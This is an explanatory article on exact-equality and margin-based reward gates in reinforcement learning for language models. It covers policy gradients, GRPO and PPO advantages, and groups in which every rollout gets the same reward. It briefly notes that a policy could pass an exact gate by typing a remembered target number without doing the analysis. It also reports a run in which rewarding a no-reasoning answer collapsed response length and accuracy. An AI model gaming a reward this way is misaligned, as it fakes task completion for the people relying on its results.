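# Exact-equality pass gates and margin-based gates in reinforcement-learning environments

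## How a reward becomes a training update

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, and an environment (the program that sets the task and runs it) scores the attempt with a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. For tasks with a known answer, the simplest rule for computing the reward is an exact-equality gate, which compares the attempt's result with a stored reference result and gives a reward only if the two are identical. The main alternative is a margin-based gate, which also gives some reward to results within a margin of the reference.

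Suppose an agent has to rerun a published data analysis and report the accuracy the original team got, 0.8472. Its four attempts return 0.8469, 0.8475, 0.8470 and 0.8481. All four found the data, fitted the right kind of model and landed within 0.001 of the target, and a different random seed could explain the remaining difference. But the checker tests for equality, so all four receive 0, the same score as an irrelevant answer. The agent learns nothing from this batch because "zero rewards yield zero gradients", as Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) put it in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*.

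### Policy, rollout and expected reward

The model in training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defines a stochastic policy as a probability distribution from which the agent samples its actions. For a language model, the actions are tokens, the word fragments it writes one after another. Because the tokens are sampled, the same policy can produce two different answers to the same task.

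One complete attempt is a rollout, written $\tau$. For an agent it includes every command the agent issued and everything the environment sent back. The reward for the whole attempt is $R(\tau)$, and training tries to raise the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)],$$

which is the average reward over all the rollouts the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else, then $J$ on a given task is just the success probability $p$, the chance that one rollout passes. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a language model, so algorithms estimate it from a handful of sampled rollouts.

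### The policy gradient

To raise $J$, the algorithm needs its gradient, the direction in parameter space along which $J$ climbs fastest. The formula is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big],$$

where $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of the whole rollout under the current policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it in a few lines. $J$ is a sum, over all possible rollouts, of probability times reward. Only the probability depends on $\theta$, so the gradient of the sum is the sum of $R(\tau)\,\nabla p_\theta(\tau)$. The identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ then turns this back into an average over rollouts, and an average is something one can estimate by sampling.

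The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each action given what came before, and each response from the environment. Taking the logarithm also turns this product into a sum. The terms for the starting state and the environment's responses don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient, leaving a sum of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's actions. The algorithm therefore needs no model of how the environment works, and the environment can be a compiler or a physics simulator.

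$\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)$ is the direction that makes rollout $\tau$ more likely, and the algorithm moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the rollout's reward. A reward of 2 makes this step twice as large as a reward of 1 would, and a reward of 0 produces no step. A rollout with reward 0 may still become less likely, since probabilities sum to one and other rollouts are becoming more likely.

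The formula contains the gradient of the log-probability but no gradient of $R$, so the four zeros above are not explained by the equality check being a step function, flat everywhere except at one point. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) describes two kinds of estimator. The pathwise estimator differentiates through the function being optimised and requires it to be continuous, so it would fail on a step function. The score-function estimator, which is another name for the policy gradient, also works when the function is discontinuous. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason the score-function estimator suits classical reinforcement learning, where actions are often discrete and rewards often have no derivative.

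Even when the gate is abrupt, $J$ can be smooth. Suppose the policy chooses among ten strings, exactly one of which is right, and gives the right one a probability of $p = 0.1$. Then $J = 0.1$. If the policy computes its probabilities in the usual way, by applying a softmax to one raw score per string, then raising the right string's score increases $J$ at a rate of $p(1-p) = 0.09$. The reward is all or nothing, but $J$ depends on $\theta$ only through the probability of passing, which changes slightly when $\theta$ changes slightly.

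The score-function estimator uses only the value of the reward. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* notes that it ignores the local shape of the reward function. If the gate returns 0 for both 0.8470 and "banana", the difference between them has no effect on the update. Closeness to the reference can affect training only if the reward function gives closer answers a different reward. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) interprets the gradient as the covariance between the reward and $\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)$. This covariance is zero when the reward never varies.

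### Baseline and advantage

The formula is correct on average, but the estimate is noisy with only a few rollouts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the noise is worse when rewards are sparse, because the samples are all zeros and ones. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from every reward, which gives the advantage, $R(\tau) - b$. The update then makes rollouts that score above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely, so failures also affect the update.

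Subtracting a baseline $b$ does not bias the gradient, as long as $b$ does not depend on the action being evaluated. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) states the general result. GRPO and PPO, the two algorithms that matter most here, differ mainly in how they obtain a good baseline.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes the baseline from other attempts at the same task. The policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts for one task; *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

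$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

In a group of four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25, so the differences from the mean are 0.75 for the pass and −0.25 for each failure. Dividing these by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, gives advantages of about 1.73 for the pass and −0.58 for each failure. (Code that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator gets 0.5 instead, and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.) The algorithm multiplies the log-probability gradient of every token in a rollout by that rollout's advantage. This pushes the probability of the successful attempt up and the probability of each failure down, about a third as strongly. For the four near misses in the opening case, the mean and every difference from it are 0, so their rewards produce no update.

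Dividing by the standard deviation is optional, and people disagree about whether to do it. The division has the largest effect when nearly all rollouts in a group get the same result. In a group of 64 with one pass, the pass has an advantage of about 0.98 before the division and about 7.9 after it. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division on the grounds that it biases training towards tasks that the policy nearly always passes or nearly always fails. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges this bias but notes that omitting the division gives less weight to hard tasks on which a single rollout finds the answer, which may be exactly the ones worth learning from.

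The group mean includes each rollout's own reward in its baseline. An older method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, averages only the *other* rollouts, which gives 1 and −1/3 in the example. These are the Dr. GRPO values, 0.75 and −0.25, multiplied by 4/3. In general, the two methods differ only by a constant factor of $G/(G-1)$.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from a second network, the value function, which learns to predict the reward still to come from each point in a rollout. PPO, as set out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by an estimated advantage, just as GRPO does. *DeepSeekMath* describes PPO's value function as a baseline. If the value function predicts 0.25 at the start of the task and the rollout passes, the advantage there is 0.75, the same difference as in the group of four. PPO can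 therefore learn from a single rollout per task, but it needs a further model, typically about as large as the policy, which takes up memory and may predict badly. Because the baseline is a prediction, PPO also treats a run of failures a little differently from GRPO. Four zeros against a prediction of 0.25 give four advantages of −0.25, and PPO makes all four rollouts less likely until the value function predicts 0.

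Both algorithms also limit how far one update can move the probability of an action, and their standard forms for language models penalize drift from a frozen earlier copy of the model. GRPO puts this penalty directly in the loss, separately from the advantage. In the discussion of gates, "no gradient" therefore means no gradient *from the reward*. The penalty can still move the parameters, but only back towards the earlier model.

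### Gates and where they sit in a reward

A gate is a condition in the reward function that must hold for the environment to give some or all of the reward. Let $g$ be 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and let $q$ be a score for anything else the designer wants to reward, such as tidy code or a short answer. The reward can be the gate alone, $R = g$, or a weighted sum, $R = w_1 g + w_2 q$. The gate can also multiply the other terms, $R = g \times q$, so that they count only when the condition holds.

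All three arrangements occur in the documentation of OpenEnv, a library for building reinforcement-learning environments. OpenEnv computes rewards with rubrics, small pieces of code that each return a score for an action and its outcome. OpenEnv's *Rubrics* describes a rubric named Gate, which applies a threshold to the score from another rubric. If that inner score is below the threshold, Gate returns 0.0; otherwise it returns the inner score unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5 around a rubric that returns the fraction of tests passed, a program that passes 40% of its tests receives 0 and one that passes 60% receives 0.6. The default threshold in OpenEnv's source code is 1.0, with the comment "must pass completely". Gate is an exact-equality gate when it wraps a rubric that returns 1.0 for a match and 0.0 for a mismatch. It would act as a tolerance band if it wrapped a rubric that scored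 closeness and used a lower threshold.

The tutorial's own examples show the three placements. The first is the Gate just described, at 0.5 on the tests. The second puts a Gate on compilation inside a weighted sum, with weight 0.2, next to the fraction of tests passed (0.5) and a style score (0.3). The third uses a container named Sequential, which runs rubrics in order, returns 0 as soon as one of them returns 0, and otherwise returns the score of the last. There, a Gate on compilation and a Gate at 0.5 on the tests stand in front of a sum of tests (0.7) and style (0.3). Sequential does no multiplication in its code, but the result is the same as multiplying the last score by two conditions worth 0 or 1. Working the examples through for four programs with perfect style gives:

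| Program | Gate alone | Gate as a term in a sum | Gates in front of a sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does not compile | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Compiles, passes 40% of tests | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Compiles, passes 60% of tests | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Compiles, passes all tests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Many authors prefer to multiply because adding lets a policy that can't write working code still collect reward for tidy code, as the 0.30 in the first row shows. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, describes such a change, "from sum to gate". The new reward multiplies the side terms by a gate, then adds them to the answer's F1 score (a measure of overlap with the reference, from 0 to 1). The gate is F1 times the sigmoid of F1, so it rises gradually from 0 at F1 = 0 to about 0.31 at F1 = 0.5 and about 0.73 for a perfect answer.

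A single reward can also use the same gate twice. In *StructReward* (2026), on reasoning about images and text, a correct final answer earns 0.25. Answer correctness also multiplies a second term, with weight 0.75, for intermediate steps that match a reference, so a response with a wrong final answer can earn only the 0.10 for correct formatting.

*H²R* (2026) tested the multiplying gate on mathematics problems. A correct solution earns 0.6, plus up to 0.4 for the quality of its steps, and a wrong one earns 0. The model reached 45.65% accuracy with this reward, 41.30% with a softened gate and 39.13% with no gate. The share of wrong answers with a high score for their steps was 0.0%, 18.7% and 34.2%, respectively. These results are in the expected direction, but the accuracy gap may be only two or three problems, because the three accuracy figures equal 21/46, 19/46 and 18/46 to two decimals.

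When correctness is strictly 0 or 1, multiplying the correctness reward by a side factor $S$ is equivalent to adding a bonus of $S - 1$ for correct answers only, since both give $S$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) proves this equivalence and shows that it fails for continuous rewards. With continuous rewards, the multiplied form matched ordinary GRPO's task reward while controlling length, whereas bonuses given only above a hard threshold did worse and produced answers that were too short.

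The placement of the gate also determines what happens to a group in which every attempt fails it. Suppose the agent that had to report 0.8472 earns 0.7 for equality plus 0.3 times a style score, and that two of its four near misses score 1.0 for style and the other two 0.6. The rewards are 0.30, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.18. GRPO subtracts the mean of 0.24, divides by the standard deviation of 0.06, and gets advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The result is a full-strength update based entirely on style. If the equality gate multiplies the style score instead, all four rewards are 0 again.

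## Why a reward that does not vary teaches nothing

GRPO learns only from differences between rewards, so four near misses that all earn 0 produce no update from the reward. The same is true of four rollouts that all earn 0.3 or all earn 1. One derivation of this averages over every rollout the policy might produce, and the other uses only the few rollouts in a single group. The two derivations give different results for what a constant reward does to one training step.

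### In expectation

Suppose every rollout the policy could produce earned the same reward $c$. Then the expected reward is $c$ for any setting of the parameters, so its gradient must be zero. The policy-gradient formula gives the same answer, starting from the fact that probabilities sum to 1:

$$\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \sum_\tau \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\tau) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = 0.$$

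The second step takes the gradient of both sides, and the third uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. The last sum is the expected gradient of the log-probability, which is zero. Multiplying it by a constant reward $c$ still gives zero.

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimization, calls this result the Expected Grad-Log-Prob lemma and uses it to show that subtracting a constant baseline $b$ from every reward does not change the expected gradient. By the same lemma, a constant reward produces an expected gradient of zero, so it is useless for training.

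The earlier example of ten strings shows the cancellation in numbers. The policy samples the right string with probability $p = 0.1$. When it does, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that string's raw score is $1 - p = 0.9$. When it samples any other string, the gradient with respect to the same score is $-p = -0.1$. If every string earns 1, the average of reward times gradient is $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times (-0.1) = 0$. If only the right string earns 1, the second term is zero and the average is 0.09.

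A reward that varies only a little produces a gradient close to zero. In the ten-string example the gradient is $p(1-p)$, which is also the variance of a 0-or-1 reward, and it falls to about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001 or 0.999. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version for models that choose tokens through a softmax. The size of the expected gradient on one input is at most a constant times the reward's standard deviation on that input, raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the length of the output and on how strongly the network responds to changes in its parameters. The bound doesn't depend on the average reward, so the gradient vanishes whether a policy always fails or always passes.

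Razin and colleagues extend the bound to PPO and explain why Adam, the usual optimizer, does not fix the problem even though it rescales small gradients. Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a task with a tiny gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the other tasks.

### In a sampled group

A real training step uses only $G$ rollouts. If each of them earns $c$, the group mean is $c$ and every advantage is $c - c = 0$. This is true without averaging over all the rollouts the policy could produce, and regardless of what the unsampled ones would have earned.

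The last point separates the two derivations. With $p = 0.1$, a group of four misses the right string every time with probability $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. The expected gradient on that task is still 0.09, so the task has something to teach, but GRPO gets nothing from this particular group. (How often real training produces such groups is a separate question.)

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for the update from one group when rewards are 0 or 1. Let $k$ of the $G$ rollouts pass. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$ over the passes and $\bar{s}_-$ its average over the failures. Then, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the update is

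$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

The bracket is the direction from failures towards passes, and $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, sets how far the step goes. It may seem odd that $\sigma$ multiplies the update when GRPO divides by it. Before the division, the update is $\sigma^2(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$, and dividing by $\sigma$ removes only one of the two factors. For a group of eight, the multipliers are:

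| Passes out of 8 | With division (GRPO) | Without division (Dr. GRPO) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Strictly, GRPO's advantage formula is undefined in the top row, because it divides 0 by 0. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets the advantage to 0 in this case and describes that as standard practice, and *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does the same. Other code adds a small number to the denominator, which also makes the advantage 0. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a value of $10^{-6}$ for that number.

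### A constant reward without a group baseline

If the algorithm subtracts no baseline, a constant reward $c$ still changes the parameters. Each rollout becomes more likely in proportion to $c$, whatever it contains, and these changes cancel out only over many steps.

In the ten-string example with $c = 1$, each rollout moves the right string's raw score by 0.9 or −0.1, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaged over four rollouts, the standard deviation is 0.15. A working gate on the same task gives an expected gradient of 0.09, so in a single step, the noise from a constant reward of 1 is typically larger than the useful gradient from a working gate. More generally, OpenAI notes that terms with zero mean and nonzero variance don't bias the gradient, but the algorithm needs more rollouts to estimate it well.

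A constant reward of 0 is a special case because it also multiplies the noise by 0. Without a baseline, four failures that earn 0 leave the policy unchanged, but four passes that earn 1 move it at random. A group baseline removes this difference by subtracting the constant from every reward, so neither group moves the policy. A baseline from outside the group, such as a fixed reference value, leaves a remainder of $c - b$ on every rollout, as in the earlier PPO example.

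### A format reward that every rollout earns

Many reward functions add a small reward for correct format to the reward for a correct result. Suppose the agent that has to report 0.8472 gets 0.3 for using the required format and 0.7 for exact equality. It learned the format long ago, so it always gets the 0.3.

If all four attempts miss the reference, each gets a reward of 0.3. The mean is also 0.3, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing. Anyone watching the average reward during training might mistake the steady 0.3 for partial success.

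If one attempt matches the reference, the rewards are 1.0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The mean is 0.475, and the centred values are 0.525 for the pass and −0.175 for each failure. Without the format term, the rewards would be 0.7, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.175 and the same centred values. The 0.3 has no effect in either group. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the factor of 0.7 and gives 1.73 and −0.58, the same advantages as rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

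The format term matters while the policy is still learning the format. If all four attempts miss the reference and one also breaks the format, the rewards are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The advantages are 0.58 for the three well-formed answers and −1.73 for the malformed one. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* uses a similar reward function for programming tasks, in which a response that contains no code earns −0.25 and a program that fails to run earns 0. A group in which every attempt fails can therefore teach the policy to write code, but not to write code that works.

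The total reward can also be constant when its components vary. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that reward components which move in opposite directions can push the shared standard deviation towards zero. As an extreme example, a reward might weight equality and brevity at 0.5 each. If the only correct attempt of four is long and scores 0 for brevity, while the wrong ones are short and score 1, all four rewards are 0.5 because the brevity term cancels the difference made by the equality gate.

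### When only a minor term varies

Once every attempt has failed the gate, a side term much smaller than the style scores in the earlier example can also direct the whole update. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of up to 0.01 for short answers, meant only to break ties. All four attempts miss the reference but have the right format, and their lengths differ slightly, so the rewards are 0.309, 0.307, 0.303 and 0.301. The largest difference from the mean of 0.305 is 0.004. In the format example, the lone pass was 0.525 above its group's mean, about 130 times as far.

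The standard deviation of these four rewards is about 0.0032. Dividing by it gives advantages of 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. These are comparable to the 1.73 for a correct answer, so differences in length alone produce a nearly full-sized update.

*PRIME* (2026) shows that the squares of the normalized advantages in a group always add up to $G$, however small the original variance. If the gate gives every rollout the same score, the minor term accounts for that entire total. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so a gap of 0.0001 and a gap of 1 both give advantages of +1 and −1.

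Reducing the weight of the minor term doesn't help. If the length bonus were a tenth as large, the differences and the standard deviation would both shrink by a factor of ten and the advantages would stay the same. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that search for evidence before answering. When all rollouts in a group are correct, have searched and have incurred the same search cost, the score for relying on the evidence determines the direction of the update, whatever positive weight it has. The small number in the denominator eventually limits how much small differences are enlarged, and *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) notes that advantages shrink towards 0 once this number dominates. But at $10^{-6}$, it is about 3,000 times smaller than the standard deviation in the length example.

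Some designers want this effect. Cheng and colleagues use their evidence score to distinguish rollouts that a correctness reward would score equally. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for varied wording and structure, partly so that groups with uniform accuracy still produce an update. Compared with GRPO on accuracy alone, this reward raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all six test sets. It raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four and lowered it by about 2.5 points on the other two. These results cover mixed groups as well as uniform ones, so they do not show that updates driven by diversity alone were useful.

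Enlarging small reward differences does harm when those differences are noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies language models that recommend items, using as the reward for each item the share of surveyed people who had named it. The paper points out that a hit on an item named by one person out of 40 could receive the same advantage as a hit on an item named by all 40. In one run with this reward, the policy's KL divergence (a measure of its distance from a reference model) rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A run on another model, with an added control on length, trained normally, and the paper calls the 40-fold enlargement a worst case. With 0-or-1 rewards and groups of eight, the scaling varies by a factor of only 1.51 (0.50 divided by 0.33 in the table above).

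*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found the same split. Omitting the division improved results when a learned model supplied dense, noisy scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small study on grade-school arithmetic problems, also found little effect. A variant that omitted the division and changed the length normalization reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for standard GRPO. The runs lasted only 80 steps and used a 1-billion-parameter model. An exact gate alone gives sparse, noise-free rewards, so the division becomes a serious concern mainly when a designer adds side terms.

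Omitting the division keeps the length bonus at its intended size, with centred values of 0.004 or less. *GDPO* (2026) instead proposes normalizing each reward separately and then adding the results. *Two is better than one* (2026) does this and applies the weights after normalization, so a weight of 0.01 would shrink the largest length advantage from 1.26 to about 0.013. It separates its two rewards because, when they were combined before normalization, one contributed about ten times as much to the gradient as the other. Hu and colleagues add their bonus, which rewards correct solutions that differ from earlier ones, directly to the finished advantage. When every rollout in a group is correct, the size of the update then depends on a coefficient that the designer chooses.

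### When the gate multiplies the other terms

As the style example showed, a group in which every attempt fails produces no update under a multiplying gate. The policy therefore learns no habits from those failures, whether useful or irrelevant.

In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu and colleagues count a score for the quality of the reasoning only if the final answer is correct. They note that such a reward gives little signal on hard problems until the policy can reach correct answers reliably, so they train in two stages and add the quality score only in the second. The bonus in *ExTra* has the same limitation, and Hu and colleagues use a separate method for problems on which every rollout fails.

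When every rollout passes, a multiplying gate does not prevent the side term from determining the whole update. The gate is 1 for every rollout, so the reward equals the side term, and the update is the same as if the two were added. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* describes a similar case in which 15 of 16 responses are correct. Because the advantages must add up to zero, a correct response that is longer than average may get a negative advantage, and training then makes that response less likely.

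| Group | Gate added to a side term | Gate multiplying a side term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All fail, side term equal | No update | No update |
| All fail, side term varies | Side term determines the update | No update |
| All pass, side term varies | Side term determines the update | Side term determines the update |
| Some pass, side term varies | Both contribute, according to their sizes | Gate sets failures to 0; side term ranks the passes |

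### Limits of the claim

A constant reward cancels only if its total is the same for every rollout. Many environments give a small reward or penalty at every step, so the total depends on the number of steps. *ECHO-2* (2026), a system for distributed training, defines the return of an episode as the sum of its step rewards, as is usual. Suppose an agent loses 0.01 per step and four failed attempts take 10, 20, 20 and 30 steps. Their returns are −0.1, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.3, and their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The gate gives all four the same result, but the update trains the agent to fail quickly. A reward of +0.01 per step would train it to fail slowly.

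The advantages also depend on which rollouts are compared. The code in *ECHO-2* can normalize rewards within groups that share a starting state or across a whole batch. Suppose a batch has two tasks, and all four rollouts on task A get a reward of 0.3 while all four on task B get 0. Normalizing within each task makes all eight advantages 0. Normalizing across the batch gives the rollouts on A an advantage of +1 and those on B −1, although no rollout did better than another on the same task. If the reward on each task is the same whatever the policy does, the lemma still applies and these updates average out to essentially zero, but they add noise to each step, as a constant reward does without a baseline.

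The loss function may also contain terms that do not depend on the reward. The penalty for drifting from the reference model (the KL penalty) still acts when every advantage is 0, and so does an entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to spread probability over more tokens. Cheng and colleagues' objective includes both. The optimizer can also move the parameters, because momentum carries part of earlier gradients into the current step and weight decay shrinks the parameters whatever the rewards are. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists momentum and weight decay among the things its guarantee about gradients does not cover.

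*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested what happens in training when the reward does not vary. The researchers sampled 512 rollouts per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and kept 190 problems on which either every rollout passed or every rollout failed. They then ran GRPO on this set and on ordinary MATH, and tracked the KL divergence from the reference model, the average advantage and the accuracy. On the 190 problems, the advantage signal vanished and the KL term dominated the update. They concluded that such problems mainly hold the policy near the reference model and do little to improve it.

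This agrees with the derivation, but the average advantage is weak evidence because advantages sum to zero in every group, including groups with mixed results. The KL term's default weight in the paper's experiments was only 0.001, so "dominated" means only that this small term was larger than a reward term close to zero. The gradient of the KL penalty is also zero when the policy equals the reference model, so the penalty can only resist a change that something else has caused.

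When every response in a group fails, all the advantages are zero, so the group can't reinforce a wrong method. But if one response in a group of eight passes, it gets an advantage of about 2.65, whether the policy solved the problem or guessed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports training a model on a single hard geometry problem for which an answer with no reasoning had earned the reward. Over 58 steps, the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on a 500-problem MATH test fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

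## Why exact-equality gates so often return the same result

Exact-equality gates often produce a constant reward through two separate failures. In the first, a flat objective, the expected reward hardly changes when the policy changes, so even a perfectly computed gradient is tiny. In the second, a zero-variance group, the expected reward does depend on the policy, but the few rollouts in the group all get the same score. Sampling more rollouts makes zero-variance groups rarer but does not fix a flat objective.

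### A nearly flat objective

With a 0-or-1 gate, $J$ on one task equals the success probability $p$. Only the rollouts that pass contribute to its gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{\tau\ \text{passes}} p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) \mid \tau\ \text{passes}\big].$$

The second step divides each passing rollout's probability by $p$, which turns the sum into an average over the passes, and multiplies that average by $p$ to compensate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this average is the gradient of $\log p$.

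In the ten-string example, the average over passes for the right string's score is $1-p$, and multiplying it by $p$ gives the gradient of $p(1-p)$ found earlier. When $p$ is small, a pass is still informative, but the gradient is small because passes are rare. Near $p = 1$, the gradient vanishes because almost every rollout passes, so the average over passes is nearly the average over all rollouts, which is zero by the lemma.

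This slows training greatly, even without sampling noise. Suppose each training step changes only the right string's score, by exactly the gradient. From $p = 0.1$, the policy needs about 14 steps to reach $p = 0.5$. From $p = 0.001$, it needs about 1,000, or about 8 if each step follows the gradient of $\log p$ instead. That gradient is $1/p$ times as large, and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this factor gives more weight to inputs on which success is rare. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* builds a training method on the $\log p$ gradient, which counteracts the flat objective, but the method still makes no update on a task when none of the sampled rollouts pass.

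Razin and colleagues checked whether the objective is flat in practice, using rewards that could take any value in a fixed range. In three of the seven text-generation datasets in GRUE, many inputs had rewards that barely varied under the pretrained model, although the average reward left plenty of room for improvement. Reinforcement learning raised the reward on these inputs less than on others. Optimization was still extremely slow in separate controlled experiments that ruled out insufficient exploration as the cause.

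When a result has a continuous distribution, the probability of hitting any single value exactly is 0, so $J = 0$ for every setting of the parameters. A policy that typically lands within 0.0001 of the reference has the same $J$ as one that is off by 0.5.

Computers store rounded numbers, so in practice $p$ is tiny rather than 0. Suppose competent reruns of an analysis scatter around the reference with a standard deviation of 0.0005, about the spread of the four attempts in the opening case. If the result is a number such as an average error, stored in the usual 64-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.85 are about $10^{-16}$ apart, and the chance of a match is about one in 11 trillion. A match is more likely if the result is an accuracy, which is a count divided by the size of the test set. With 10,000 test examples, accuracy changes in steps of 0.0001, and the same scatter gives $p \approx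 0.08$. Four competent attempts would then all fail about 72% of the time, while a policy that typed a remembered 0.8472 without running the analysis would pass every time.

### Groups in which every rollout scores the same

If each of the $G$ rollouts passes independently with probability $p$, all of them pass with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a zero-variance group is therefore

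$$D(p, G) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Success probability $p$ | All 8 fail | All 8 pass | Zero variance, $G = 8$ | Zero variance, $G = 64$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 0.0% | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 0.2 | 16.8% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.0% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 3.8% |
| 0.999 | 0.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 93.8% |

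The formula gives the same value for $p$ and $1-p$, so a gate that always passes wastes as many groups as one that always fails. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a likely case. The model learned nothing from GRPO on 30 prompts and began to learn only after the set was enlarged to 1,000. With 30 prompts, training returned to each one about 80 times. After that much repetition, all eight responses to a harmful request could be acceptable refusals, each with a reward of 1, and the group would then drop out of the update. The paper offers this as an explanation but did not count such groups.

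Zero-variance groups don't necessarily lower the average update. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the update averaged over many groups of size $G$, including those that contribute nothing, is $(G-1)/G$ times the true gradient. But when the pass probability $p$ is small, that average comes from a few large, noisy updates. With $p = 0.001$ and groups of eight, about one group in 125 contains both a pass and a failure. In the ten-string example, that group typically moves the right string's score by 0.11, more than 100 times the true gradient.

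Dividing by the group's standard deviation also makes the average GRPO update smaller for small groups. Bay and Yearick compare the average update from a group of $G$ rollouts with the one a very large group would give. At a pass rate of $p = 0.05$, a group of eight gets 54% of the large-group update, and reaching 95% takes 69 rollouts. At $p = 0.5$, reaching 95% takes 11.

The formula assumes independent rollouts. A crashed server can fail a whole group at once, which makes zero-variance groups more common than it predicts. If the stored reference is wrong, $p$ may be 0 for every competent policy.

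### How good work fails an exact gate

On a hard task, $p$ may be low because the policy rarely produces acceptable work, but an exact-equality gate can also lower $p$ by rejecting work that a person would accept.

Floating-point rounding is one source of mismatches, because the result can depend on the order in which numbers are added. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so a correct program's output can differ in the last digit from one run to the next. Running times vary far more, because they depend on whatever else the machine is doing. They are nearly continuous, so a gate that requires a program to match a stored running time exactly passes almost nothing.

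When a task involves training a model, the random seed sets the initial parameters and the order of the data, so two seeds give slightly different accuracies even if the code is identical. Giving the agent the original seed helps only if its software and hardware also reproduce the original calculation.

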